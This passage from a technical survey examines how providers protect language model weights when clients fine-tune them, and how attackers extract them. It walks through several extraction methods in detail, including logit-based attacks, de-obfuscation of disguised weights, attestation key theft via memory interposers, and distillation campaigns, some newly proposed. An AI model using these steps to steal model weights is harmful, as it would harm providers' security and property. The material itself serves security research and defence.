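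OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had found the attack ten times cheaper when an attacker could use logit adjustment and log-probabilities together, so forbidding that combination was an obvious first step. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

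Going further than the 2024 attacks is expensive. Most models rescale the final hidden state to a fixed length, which puts the logits on the surface of a high-dimensional ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would reduce the unknown matrix G to a rotation, but requires roughly d²/2 outputs. The 2025 paper puts the price of these outputs at about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. By a rough extrapolation, the fitting would take thousands of years for the largest model.

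Hiding the probabilities is not always enough, however. In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) recovered an approximate output layer for a small open model using only the ranking of its tokens from most to least likely. The attack needs a long ranking, so they suggest that a provider return at most d tokens. They also point out that an interface that lets users ban tokens exposes the ranking indirectly. This weakens one defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, replacing the logit adjustment with a list of banned tokens. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) instead proposes disturbing the logits slightly so that an attacker can't count the independent directions.

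All of this concerns only the output layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover earlier layers, because those are non-linear. An offsite-tuning client gains nothing by extracting the output layer, because the package already includes its weights, W, which the client needs to compute the loss.

### The secret block from both sides

An offsite-tuning client starts with the weights on both sides of the secret block, whereas Carlini and colleagues' attacker starts with no knowledge of the weights. The consequences of this difference are deduced from the protocol, not shown by experiment.

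The client trained A₁′ and A₂′, so it knows their weights. For any text it sends to the plug-in model, it can run A₁′ on its own computers to get the exact hidden states that enter the block. If the reply contains full logits, the client can also work backwards through W to the final hidden state. In OPT-6.7B, this state has 4,096 numbers, and the roughly 50,000 logits computed from it determine it almost completely (the rescaling before W discards its overall size). Only A₂′ lies between the block's output and the final hidden state. The client can't necessarily calculate the block's output, especially if it receives logits for only some of the tokens, but it can rule out nearly all the possibilities.

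The unknown part may be smaller than the block. The layer-dropped OPT-6.7B package lacks only ten layers, or about two billion weights. The table shows how many tokens of replies would give the client as much information as those weights contain.

| What the reply contains | Information per token | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full logits | About 4,096 independent numbers | 490,000 |
| Log-probabilities of five tokens | 5 numbers | 400 million |
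| Text only | At most 15.6 bits | 2 billion, at 16 bits per weight |

These figures only compare the three kinds of reply. As with SOLID's secret layer, having enough equations doesn't guarantee success, and a functional copy may need far fewer tokens.

In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the client learned much less from logits than from hidden states, but the sentiment and entailment models returned only two logits per sentence. A language model that returns 50,000 logits per token is closer to the hidden-state case, so the finding is less reassuring for such models.

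Some evidence suggests otherwise. In *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied services that combine a public model with a small private adapter. Their attacker ran the public model locally and compared its outputs with the service's. From detailed outputs, it could often identify the type of adapter, for example in 21 of 24 cases for one RoBERTa task. With labels alone, it did little better than chance. But working out the structure first did not reduce the number of queries needed to copy the adapter, and the copy was less accurate than one made by ordinary distillation (36% against 52%). However, knowing the adapter's type is much less useful than having the exact layers on both sides of the gap.

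### Limiting what the replies reveal

The simplest remedy is to return only text, which by the count above cuts the information per token by a factor of about 4,000. Most clients lose little from this. A client that needs a confidence score for a diagnosis could receive one rounded probability instead of the logits.

Whether rate limits can prevent extraction depends on this choice. An ordinary customer could easily send 490,000 tokens in a week, so no limit that customers would tolerate would stop a client that receives full logits. Sending two billion tokens would be more conspicuous. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers can evade limits by spreading their queries over many accounts, but a plug-in model belongs to a single client, so the provider can count all queries to that model across accounts.

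The provider should also check the adapter before installing it. The client wrote the layers on both sides of the secret block, and the protocol doesn't prevent a dishonest client from returning layers designed to expose the block's values more directly instead of layers trained on its task. Honest fine-tuning normally changes weights only slightly, so the provider could compare the returned layers with the originals, accept only small or low-rank changes, and test the plug-in model on ordinary text. It could also train the returned layers a little further on public data so that the client no longer knows them exactly, as with Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' fine-tuned encoder. A careful client might still pass the checks, and the extra training could reduce accuracy somewhat.

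### Exact extraction from answers alone

Cryptographers have studied exact extraction as if the weights were a cipher's secret key. They usually target a small network of ReLU neurons, the kind in Milli and colleagues' proof. These neurons switch on at a threshold, and the boundary between two labels bends wherever one switches on or off. With enough bends, an attacker can work out the direction of each neuron's weights.

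*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from labels alone. The hardest step was recovering each neuron's sign, meaning the side of its threshold on which it is active, because the bends don't show this. The earlier method needed 100 to 1,000 bend points per neuron and many further queries around each one. The new method reuses about 50 points the attacker already has and needs no further queries. In a separate test of this step, it got 506 of 510 signs right on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons.

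The full attack worked on networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, trained to recognise handwritten digits or clothing. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. If they take the usual 784 pixels as input, these networks have about 14,000 weights each. The ten layers missing from the OPT-6.7B package have over 140,000 times as many weights.

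These methods face obstacles besides size. Ito and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any real numbers as input, and that the network computes with high precision. A language model accepts only tokens, returns numbers of limited precision, and contains attention and normalisation steps that these methods can't handle. Carlini and colleagues listed much the same obstacles in 2024, and none of the newer results removes any of them.

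More access doesn't yet make extraction much more effective. Biswas and colleagues let their extraction program read the target's gradients, hidden states and even its true weights at some stages. For their two smallest artificial networks, the copies agreed with the original on about 99% of inputs or more. For two classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, agreement was 56% and 58%, compared with about 10% for guessing. These two copies beat the distillation baseline but were too inaccurate to have commercial value.

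### Copying behaviour at scale

Theory is more favourable to functional extraction. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, give an efficient algorithm that copies any model from a mathematically simple class with well-chosen queries. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) extends the guarantee to a class that its authors consider a reasonable approximation of modern language models. The attacker needs the logits, however, and the number of queries can still be enormous even though it grows only polynomially.

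Companies copy models by training their own on the original models' answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), that report names seven laboratories and attributes 151 million exchanges to a single operation by Alibaba. The largest case known before then was the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The NSA, CISA and FBI say such campaigns send their requests through cloud providers, resellers and shared subscriptions, so that no single provider sees the whole pattern.

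The most valuable target is the reasoning that the model writes before its answer. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, begun in early July 2026, to extract this reasoning. The operators manipulated their conversations with the model and didn't break into any system.

Restricting the model's replies seems to help against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods reduced the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to limits on access to Claude's reasoning. A provider of tuned models could also withhold their reasoning. However, these figures don't measure the quality of the models that distillers trained on the data they collected.

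Misuse by a tuning client is harder to detect than these campaigns. The client has a contract and a good reason to send thousands of similar queries, so its traffic looks the same whether or not the client trains a model on the answers.

A client that starts from the emulator may need fewer queries, because it doesn't have to teach a different model from the beginning. An emulator with exact layers probably helps, as the real first layers helped Li and colleagues' attacker, but how much it helps with a language model is uncertain. For copying general abilities, a strong open model may well be the better starting point.

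On the client's own task, the emulator would probably need very little further training to match the plug-in model. The tuned emulators for OPT-1.3B already came close, and the client could train on the answers it gets from ordinary use of the plug-in model.

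## Enclaves, disguised weights and encrypted training

An emulator reduces the tuned model's accuracy somewhat and leaves the client with a substitute that it can retrain. A provider avoids both problems if it uses its real model in training, either inside hardware that the client cannot read or under encryption. The tuned model should then be about as good as one tuned normally, and the weights are as safe as the hardware or the encryption.

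### What an enclave isolates

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, so the operating system and the machine's administrator can start or stop the program inside but cannot read its data. Before sending any weights, the provider uses a check called attestation to confirm that it is dealing with a real enclave and not a program that imitates one. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The provider verifies the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program, and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The provider should also examine that program carefully, because an enclave does not stop a badly written program from sending the weights out.

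Speed has been the main obstacle. Enclaves on ordinary processors cannot use a graphics card, and many have little memory. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives 128 megabytes for the first version of Intel's SGX and 16 to 64 megabytes for ARM's TrustZone, while a single weight matrix of LLaMA-3 8B takes 112 megabytes. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites slowdowns of up to 50 times for running a whole model in an enclave, and *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports an average slowdown of 112 times. Both slowdowns are for answering queries. Training needs more memory, because the enclave also has to store hidden states and gradients.

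Newer server processors support enclaves of many gigabytes, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics cards have their own protected mode. In this mode, a card computes at close to its normal speed, and most of the slowdown comes from encrypting the traffic between card and processor. A client with this hardware could tune the provider's complete model without seeing any of it, but many clients don't have the hardware. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, write that mature support is largely confined to recent Nvidia server cards.

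### Physical access to the machine

An enclave is most useful to a provider when the client owns the computer, but the client can then also open the case. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks that rely on this physical access. Each places a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The parts for Battering RAM cost about $50, and the TEE.fail equipment cost less than $1,000.

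WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory: the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers used these repetitions to work out the keys that Intel processors use for attestation. A client with such a key can sign a false report that passes every check, so the provider sends its weights to an ordinary program, where the client can read them. The TEE.fail researchers also used stolen keys to bypass the attestation of Nvidia's protected graphics cards.

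Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from the protection they promise for their enclaves. A provider can reduce the risk by requiring the enclave to run in a third party's data centre, so that the client never has physical access to the machine.

### ObfuscaTune: rotated weights outside a small enclave

*ObfuscaTune* (Frikha, Walha and colleagues, 2025) assumes such a third company, a cloud operator that hosts both the model and the data and might try to steal them. The method keeps only about 5% of the model in the enclave and uses an unprotected graphics card to do the heavy multiplications on disguised weights.

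The disguise is an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that RRᵀ = I. For a weight matrix W, the enclave draws a random R and gives the graphics card W\* = RᵀW. When a hidden state h arrives, the enclave sends hR, and the card computes

(hR)(RᵀW) = hW

The card computes the correct product without access to h or W. The enclave multiplies the matrices that produce a block's output by a random matrix on the other side, then reverses this multiplication when the card returns the result. The token table, the normalisation steps and the output layer stay inside the enclave.

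Frikha and colleagues tuned four sizes of GPT-2 with LoRA. These are the results for GPT2-XL, in percent:

| Benchmark | Ordinary LoRA tuning | ObfuscaTune | Offsite-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | 32.4 | 32.6 | 19.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 34.2 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| PIQA | 74.1 | 73.9 | 73.6 |
| SciQ | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.2 |

The disguise barely reduces accuracy, as expected of a method that computes the same products. Its lead over offsite-tuning on WebQuestions, however, is partly due to different training. In Xiao and colleagues' own set-up, which produced the 19.9%, the emulator method scored 6.5 points lower than full fine-tuning, a gap about half the 12.7-point difference in the table.

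R has to be orthogonal, or nearly so, because computers round their results. A matrix that stretches some vectors much more than others magnifies the rounding errors, which build up from layer to layer. The condition number measures this unevenness, and an orthogonal matrix has the lowest possible value, 1. On WebQuestions, GPT2-small scored 16.8% with a condition number of 1, 15.5% with 8, and 0.3% with 160. With arbitrary random matrices, models of every size scored zero.

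Training took 1.5 times as long as usual for GPT2-small and 4.3 times as long for GPT2-XL. But Frikha and colleagues used a second graphics card in place of the enclave. A real enclave on an ordinary processor would be slower, and data would cross its boundary several times per layer.

### What rotation leaves visible

Frikha and colleagues argue that nobody outside the enclave can undo the disguise. The operator sees four equations in five unknowns (the hidden states and four weight matrices). Replacing each weight matrix W with MW, for any invertible matrix M, and adjusting the hidden states to match gives the same results, so the operator cannot tell which solution is the true one.

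That is correct for an arbitrary M, but the operator knows that R is orthogonal, and this rules out most of the solutions:

W\*ᵀW\* = WᵀRRᵀW = WᵀW

The entries of WᵀW are the dot products of W's columns, so the lengths of the columns and the angles between them stay visible. Suppose W has the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0). Their lengths are 5 and 1, and their dot product is 3. A quarter turn changes the columns to (−4, 3) and (0, 1) but leaves the lengths and the dot product unchanged. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) identifies the same leak in a scheme that disguises hidden states, and recommends non-orthogonal matrices or a few large decoy vectors.

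These angles are enough to undo the disguise if the provider built its model by fine-tuning a public one. Let P be the public version of W. The operator looks for the orthogonal matrix Q that brings QW\* as close as possible to P. This is a standard problem with an exact solution:

Q = UVᵀ, where PW\*ᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and the right-hand side is the singular value decomposition. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, Q will be close to R, and QW\* will be close to W, including most of what the private fine-tuning added. Nobody appears to have published this attack on ObfuscaTune, but it uses nothing beyond textbook algebra and the disguised weights.

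Without a public version, the operator cannot find R this way. But it may not need R, because W\* is already the real layer in rotated coordinates, and a working copy does not require the original coordinates. The operator still lacks the enclave's 5% and the rotations that connect one disguised matrix to the next. In GPT2-XL, a rotation has about 1.3 million free parameters, compared with 31 million weights in a layer, so the operator already has most of the model.

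Learning the missing parts would be easier with queries. Frikha and colleagues rule out such queries because the enclave responds only to the client. This argument fails if the client owns the computer or shares its queries with the operator, because an authorised client could then send any text and record the disguised hidden states that leave the enclave at every layer.

They also suggest drawing new matrices every hour, which takes less than ten seconds for GPT2-XL. An operator that has kept both versions can cancel the change. If W\*₁ = R₁ᵀW and W\*₂ = R₂ᵀW, then

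W\*₂ = (R₂ᵀR₁)W\*₁

It knows W\*₁ and W\*₂, so it can solve for the matrix in brackets and convert everything it records later into the first disguise.

### Matching columns to a public model

Most schemes that combine an enclave with an unprotected graphics card use a disguise that takes even less computation. Of the nine that Wang and colleagues reviewed, most reorder the columns of each weight matrix, multiply each column by a secret number, or do both. For a matrix with n rows and n columns, the enclave can reverse these changes with about n operations per token, while multiplying by the matrix takes n². If undoing the disguise also took n² operations, there would be no point in using the graphics card.

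Neither change affects a column's direction. Suppose private fine-tuning changes a public model's column from (3, 4) to (3.1, 3.9). If the scheme then doubles this to (6.2, 7.8) and moves it elsewhere in the matrix, it still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4). The ArrowMatch attack compares every disguised column with every public one and pairs those with the closest directions. It then corrects the lengths using a small set of examples labelled by the protected model. It recovered the weights with over 98% accuracy, and the copies performed nearly as well as if the provider had not disguised the weights.

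Wang and colleagues proposed ArrowCloak as a remedy. It replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

and then reorders the columns. The numbers pᵢ and qᵢ differ from column to column, while v is one secret vector for the whole matrix. Adding v changes the directions, and ArrowMatch then did little better than an attacker who could only query the model. The enclave's extra work is small because it needs only the product of the input with v, which it subtracts from the result in the right proportions.

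But every column now contains a multiple of the same vector. The ArrowRevelio attack of Liu and colleagues uses this in four steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition of the disguised matrix, after subtracting the average column. The largest component points almost exactly along v.
2. Remove that direction from the disguised columns and from the public ones.
3. Pair the remaining columns by direction, using each exactly once.
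4. Estimate pᵢ and the multiple of v for each pair, and undo them.

The attack doesn't query the model or use any training data. In six tests on text and image models, it restored 99.92% to 100% of the columns to their original positions. The copied classifiers made the same predictions as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs. The attack on BERT, a small language model, took under 12 seconds.

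ArrowCloak also came with a security argument based on learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be hard. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction, because Wang's group rewrote their disguise to look like an instance of the problem but did not show that anyone who could remove the disguise could also solve the problem.

Using more secret vectors makes the model harder to copy but gives the enclave more work. With 512 of them on BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, the copy agreed with the original on 48% of inputs in a two-answer task, which is no better than chance. But by operation count, the enclave would then do as much arithmetic as if it ran all the protected multiplications itself.

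### Changing the disguise gives the attacker more to compare

Several schemes draw new secrets every few queries, on the assumption that an attacker would otherwise collect too much under one disguise. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, turned this precaution into the basis of an attack called Collapse. They show that seven published schemes are all special cases of

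(W + S + L)DΠ

where S changes a few entries, L is a mask of low rank r, D rescales the columns and Π reorders them. Each refresh changes L, D and Π, but W and S stay the same.

To find which columns correspond in two versions, the attacker takes k columns from each, puts them side by side and computes the rank, the number of independent directions among them. If both sets come from the same k original columns, the rank is k + 2r, because each mask adds r directions. Every column without a partner raises the rank by one. With k = 32 and r = 2, a complete match gives a rank of 36. The attacker swaps columns until the rank falls to that value, then identifies the individual pairs in the same way.

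Next, the attacker removes the masks. The masks of two versions together affect only 2r directions, which the attacker finds by comparing different groups of columns. Four versions are enough, because the second pair has its masks in other directions and the attacker can use each pair to recover what is masked in the other. Finally, the attacker matches the columns to the public model and fine-tunes the result on up to 1% of the task's training data.

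Across ten combinations of model and task, copies made from weights disguised by ArrowCloak averaged 90.3% accuracy. The original model scored 91.1% after the same fine-tuning, and the public model 62.5%. Zhou and colleagues then propose a disguise that mixes columns together. This reduced the copies' accuracy to 62.2%, with about the same overhead as ArrowCloak. They tested it only against the unmodified attack, and ArrowCloak had also withstood the attack it was designed to stop. Zhou and colleagues do not claim general security.

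### Noise that repeats itself

The attack by Saini and colleagues needs no public model. Its main target is the design of TransLinkGuard, a scheme that reorders the rows of a weight matrix W by a secret permutation ρ. The enclave must reorder each hidden state a in the same way, and it adds random noise m beforehand so that nobody can compare the two orders. The graphics card computes

(a + m)ρ · ρᵀW = aW + mW

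and the enclave subtracts mW.

Computing mW for fresh noise takes as much work as computing aW. In tests with LLaMA-3 8B on Intel hardware, the first token of an answer took 187 seconds with fresh noise. Preparing a few noise vectors and their products in advance, then mixing them in random proportions, cut the wait to 3.6 seconds. But with ten prepared vectors, all the noise lies in a ten-dimensional space, while the hidden state at that point has 14,336 dimensions.

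The attacker controls everything outside the enclave, so it can send the enclave any hidden state. The attacker first sends zeros about a dozen times and gets back pure noise, which reveals the ten dimensions the noise occupies and makes it possible to filter the noise out. It then sends vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and finds the permutation by seeing where the 1 ends up. In a simulation of the protocol, recovering the secrets of one LLaMA-3 8B layer took about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours.

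| Attack | What it undoes | Public base model needed? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArrowMatch (2025) | Reordered and rescaled columns | Yes | Over 98% accuracy in recovering weights |
| Precomputed noise (February 2026) | A permutation hidden by reused noise | No | One LLaMA-3 8B layer in about six minutes |
| ArrowRevelio (August 2026) | ArrowCloak | Yes, the exact one in the main tests | 99.92% to 100% of columns put back in place |
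| Collapse (September 2026) | ArrowCloak and related schemes that refresh their secrets | Yes, plus some task data | Copies within about a point of the original |

A provider that trained its model from scratch has more protection against three of these attacks. It loses some of that protection if it has ever released an older version of the model or an emulator containing exact layers, because an attacker could use either as the reference. Collapse needs the public model only at the end, after it has removed the low-rank masks and mainly the order and scale of the columns remain unknown.

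All four attacks target systems that answer queries, not systems that train. ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio would probably also work against LoRA tuning, because the base weights are frozen and the graphics card holds them in disguised form throughout. A disguise for training would also have to cover the backward pass, which gives the attacker further products of the same weights. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, similarly describes schemes with security guarantees as slow and efficient schemes as insecure.

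### Computing with secret shares

Secure multi-party computation needs no enclave. The parties split every secret number into random-looking shares and calculate with the shares. In arithmetic modulo 100, for example, only the last two digits count. If the client's secret is x = 7, the client picks a random number, 62, keeps it, and sends the provider 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which counts as 7. The provider splits its secret weight w = 3 into 81 for the client and 22 for itself. Neither party learns anything from the share it receives, since every value from 0 to 99 was equally likely.

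To add x and w, each party adds its own two shares. The client gets 43 and the provider gets 67, which sum to 110, or 10 modulo 100. To multiply x by a public number, each party multiplies its share of x by that number. Neither operation requires the parties to communicate.

Multiplying x by w is harder because both are secret. A dealer, who must not collude with either party, first gives them shares of two random numbers and their product, say a = 5, b = 9 and c = 45. The parties reveal x − a = 2 and w − b = −6 to each other, which gives nothing away as long as they never use a and b again for other secrets. They then use

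xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b)

which comes to 45 + 18 − 30 − 12 = 21. Each party computes its share of this from its shares of a, b and c. A neural network also needs operations such as comparing two secret numbers, and these take several rounds of messages.

### VeilTune: accuracy and cost

VeilTune runs the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update in this form. At the end, the provider receives the trained LoRA adapter and the client receives nothing. Xie and colleagues prove that during training the client sees only random numbers that do not depend on the adapter, so it never gets the replies that their own extraction attack relies on. The proof assumes that both parties follow the protocol and that the dealer is honest.

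They tested it on RoBERTa-large with 16 training examples per class. Accuracy is in percent:

| Task | Same training without encryption | VeilTune |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.7 | 86.4 |
| Yelp | 92.0 | 90.3 |
| AG News | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| RTE | 66.5 | 65.0 |

The small losses come from rounding. After each multiplication, the parties drop surplus digits from their own shares. Occasionally the shortened shares no longer combine correctly, and the result is wrong by billions. VeilTune detects any step with an impossibly large gradient and cancels it without revealing this to either party. It cancelled about a tenth of the steps on SST-2 and half on Yelp, where the texts are longer. In an RTE run without this check, accuracy stayed at 52.7%, near chance.

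The protocol is practical for small jobs on a fast connection. The figures below are for SST-2 on a 3-gigabit network. The two comparison methods ran on different hardware.

| Method | Time | Data per party |
|---|---|---|
| VeilTune | 2.5 hours | 3.9 terabytes |
| SecP-Tuning | 8.8 hours | 14.2 terabytes |
| Full fine-tuning under encryption | 65.9 hours | 67.4 terabytes |

On a 200-megabit connection with longer delays, VeilTune took 27.7 hours. SST-2 has only 32 training examples at this setting, averaging 17 tokens each, and the protocol went through them about 150 times. That works out to roughly 48 megabytes of traffic per token processed. The dealer's random numbers add about a quarter more.

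### What it would cost to hide the base model

VeilTune protects only the small adapter. Because the base model, RoBERTa-large, is public, the client can run the first 16 of the 24 layers on its own computer without encryption. In the other eight, multiplying by a base weight needs no communication, as with the public number in the example above. A provider that needs to keep its base model secret would lose both advantages.

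The extra traffic might still be modest for a model this small. The base weights are frozen, so the parties could reveal their masked form W − B once, which would take about 2.4 gigabytes for all 24 layers. After that, they would exchange only masked hidden states or gradients for each multiplication. By a rough count, that adds 0.6 gigabytes to the 26 gigabytes a training step already uses. The first 16 layers would need about 40 gigabytes for the 32 examples, but only once, because frozen layers always give the same output for the same example. Altogether, hiding the base would add a few percent to the 3.9 terabytes, not counting the dealer's numbers. A client with thousands of examples, each seen only once or twice, would need proportionally much more traffic for the early layers.

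Full fine-tuning under encryption took 17 times as much communication as VeilTune. This ratio is a poor guide to how much communication keeping the base model secret adds, because full fine-tuning updates every weight and doesn't use VeilTune's more efficient methods for the non-linear steps.

Those non-linear steps account for most of the traffic whether or not the base is public, and they require much more of it in larger models. VeilTune transfers almost a kilobyte for each number that goes through the activation function in RoBERTa's per-token networks. LLaMA-2-7B has 32 layers with 11,008 of these numbers per token, so at the same rate its activation functions alone would need over 300 megabytes per token. One pass over a million tokens, a small training set for a language model, would transfer more than 300 terabytes, which would take about nine days on the 3-gigabit network.

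### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, the client encrypts its data and sends it to the provider, which computes on the data without decrypting it. The provider uses its own unencrypted weights on its own machines, so it can keep the base model secret. The client decrypts the results, which can still reveal the model, as PrivTuner's logits did. In another design that Xie and colleagues cite, the provider trains an adapter encrypted under the client's key, so the adapter belongs to the client from the start.

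Computing on encrypted numbers is extremely slow. Frikha and colleagues cite slowdowns of about 100,000 times for homomorphic encryption and about 100 times for multi-party computation, from 2021 papers on much smaller models. At the homomorphic encryption rate, a one-hour tuning job would take more than 11 years, though newer methods and hardware may have improved on these figures.

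## What model providers offer clients today

In late 2026, providers still usually offer the simplest arrangement, in which the client uploads its examples and the provider keeps the tuned model. A search of the developer pages on tuning from OpenAI, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Thinking Machines and Apple found no emulator. The search did not cover smaller vendors or private contracts.

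| Arrangement | What the client receives | Who sees the client's data | What the provider exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted tuning (OpenAI, Google, AWS) | Access to a tuned model over the internet | The company that runs the service | The tuned model's answers |
| Remote training loop (Tinker) | A trained LoRA adapter | Thinking Machines | Nothing secret, because the base models are public |
| Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | A model running in its own building | Only the client, if the system is air-gapped | All weights, behind hardware protection |
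| Apple's adapter toolkit | The complete on-device model and training code | Only the developer | All weights, behind a licence |
| Open-weight model tuned in-house | All weights | Only the client | Nothing secret |

### Tuning on the provider's machines

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped letting new organisations create fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it shut out existing customers that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers lose the option on 6 January 2027. Tuned models last only as long as their base models, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer that tunes one of these at the last moment will be able to use it for little more than a week. OpenAI's *Deprecations* had already set 23 October 2026 as the end date for tuned versions of several older models, including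 GPT-3.5 and o4-mini. The closure covers the self-serve platform, so some large customers may still have private arrangements.

Google still offers hosted tuning for recent Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, the client uploads a file of examples to Google's storage and chooses a few settings, such as adapter size. The client gets back the name of a tuned model and an address for sending queries, but no weights.

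The client can also tune by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that score well on a test the client chooses. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite for this, and gives the price of using a tuned model as 1.5 times that of the base model. The client can run the test on its own web service, in which case Google Cloud sends the candidate answers there. The client could also use those answers to train a copy of the model, though it could collect much the same material through ordinary queries.

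AWS sells fine-tuning for its own models and those of other companies. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Amazon's Nova and Titan models, several of Meta's open Llama models and one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The page mentions no restriction on new customers.

The closest product to an emulator is Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*. A teacher model writes up to five answers to each of the client's prompts, and Google trains a student model on these answers. The student learns to imitate a stronger model, as a distilled emulator does, but here the student is the finished product.

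### A training loop with remote weights

Thinking Machines launched Tinker in October 2025. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes it as a service for tuning open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The client writes the training loop on an ordinary laptop, and the company's servers do the heavy computation. A course page from the University of Virginia lists four basic operations: compute the loss and gradients on a batch, update the LoRA adapter, generate text, and save or load the state. The client has far more control than in an upload service, but it runs none of the model's layers, and its examples still go to Thinking Machines.

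Thinking Machines' *Downloading Weights* explains that Tinker clients can download the trained adapter. They can then merge it into a copy of the base model from Hugging Face and run the result anywhere. Tinker therefore keeps the weights remote for convenience, not secrecy. This also applies to the company's first model, Inkling, whose full weights are public and which clients can tune on Tinker, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

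A provider with secret weights could offer the same kind of interface, but letting clients download the adapter would be risky. Suppose that a LoRA adapter modifies a secret matrix W, so that the layer computes hW + hAB, and that B is still zero. The client trains on an input of a single token. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. After one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, A is unchanged and

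B = −η (hA)ᵀg

Every row of B is a multiple of g. A client that downloaded the adapter at this point could recover the direction of a gradient inside the secret model at every adapted layer. In split training, it would see gradients only at the cuts. Longer inputs and more elaborate training methods would obscure the values, and nobody appears to have published this attack. A provider can avoid the problem by not releasing the adapter, as Google does. The client loses little, because it could not run the adapter without the base weights.

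### Proprietary models on the client's premises

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs in the customer's own data centre. According to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025), Gemini became generally available in August 2025 on the air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, while the connected version was still in preview. Gemini is now also available on connected hardware, which Google manages inside the customer's network, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced on 2 December 2026 that customers can run Claude in their own data centres through a product called AWS AI Factories.

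Here the complete weights are on the customer's site, so a successful attack yields the exact model, whereas an attacker with an emulator would still have to rebuild the missing layers. Nvidia says that its confidential computing, the protected mode described in the previous section, secures Gemini against unauthorised access, but this is a vendor's claim, not a test result. The TEE.fail attack, which also worked against Nvidia's cards, needs physical access to a machine, which an on-premises customer may well have. This doesn't show that anyone has extracted Gemini from a customer's site, or that the same attack would work on Google's installation. Google can also choose its customers and hold them to a contract.

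Google sells this arrangement for running Gemini, but the reinforcement tuning described above runs in Google's own cloud regions. A client with an air-gapped network couldn't use offsite-tuning either, because it would have to send every later input outside that network to the plug-in model.

Many organisations that refuse to upload training data probably also object to uploading the patient notes or contracts they want the tuned model to process. Offsite-tuning suits the smaller group whose training examples are more sensitive than their later queries.

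### Apple's toolkit for its device model

Apple let developers train adapters for the language model built into its phones and computers. The model has 3 billion parameters, according to iClarified's *Apple Showcases New AI-Powered Apps Built With Foundation Models Framework* (2026). Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit that contains training code and the model's files. Developers train LoRA matrices on their own machines, so Apple doesn't see the examples. They can also run the base model directly from the toolkit, on a Mac or on a Linux machine with a graphics card. Ordinary software must therefore be able to read the weights, and the developer has the complete model rather than a compressed substitute.

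The toolkit also includes a draft model, a small version of the main one. It resembles an emulator but is used to speed up answers by predicting several tokens ahead for the main model to check. Developers train the adapter against the main model itself first and can then train the draft model to match.

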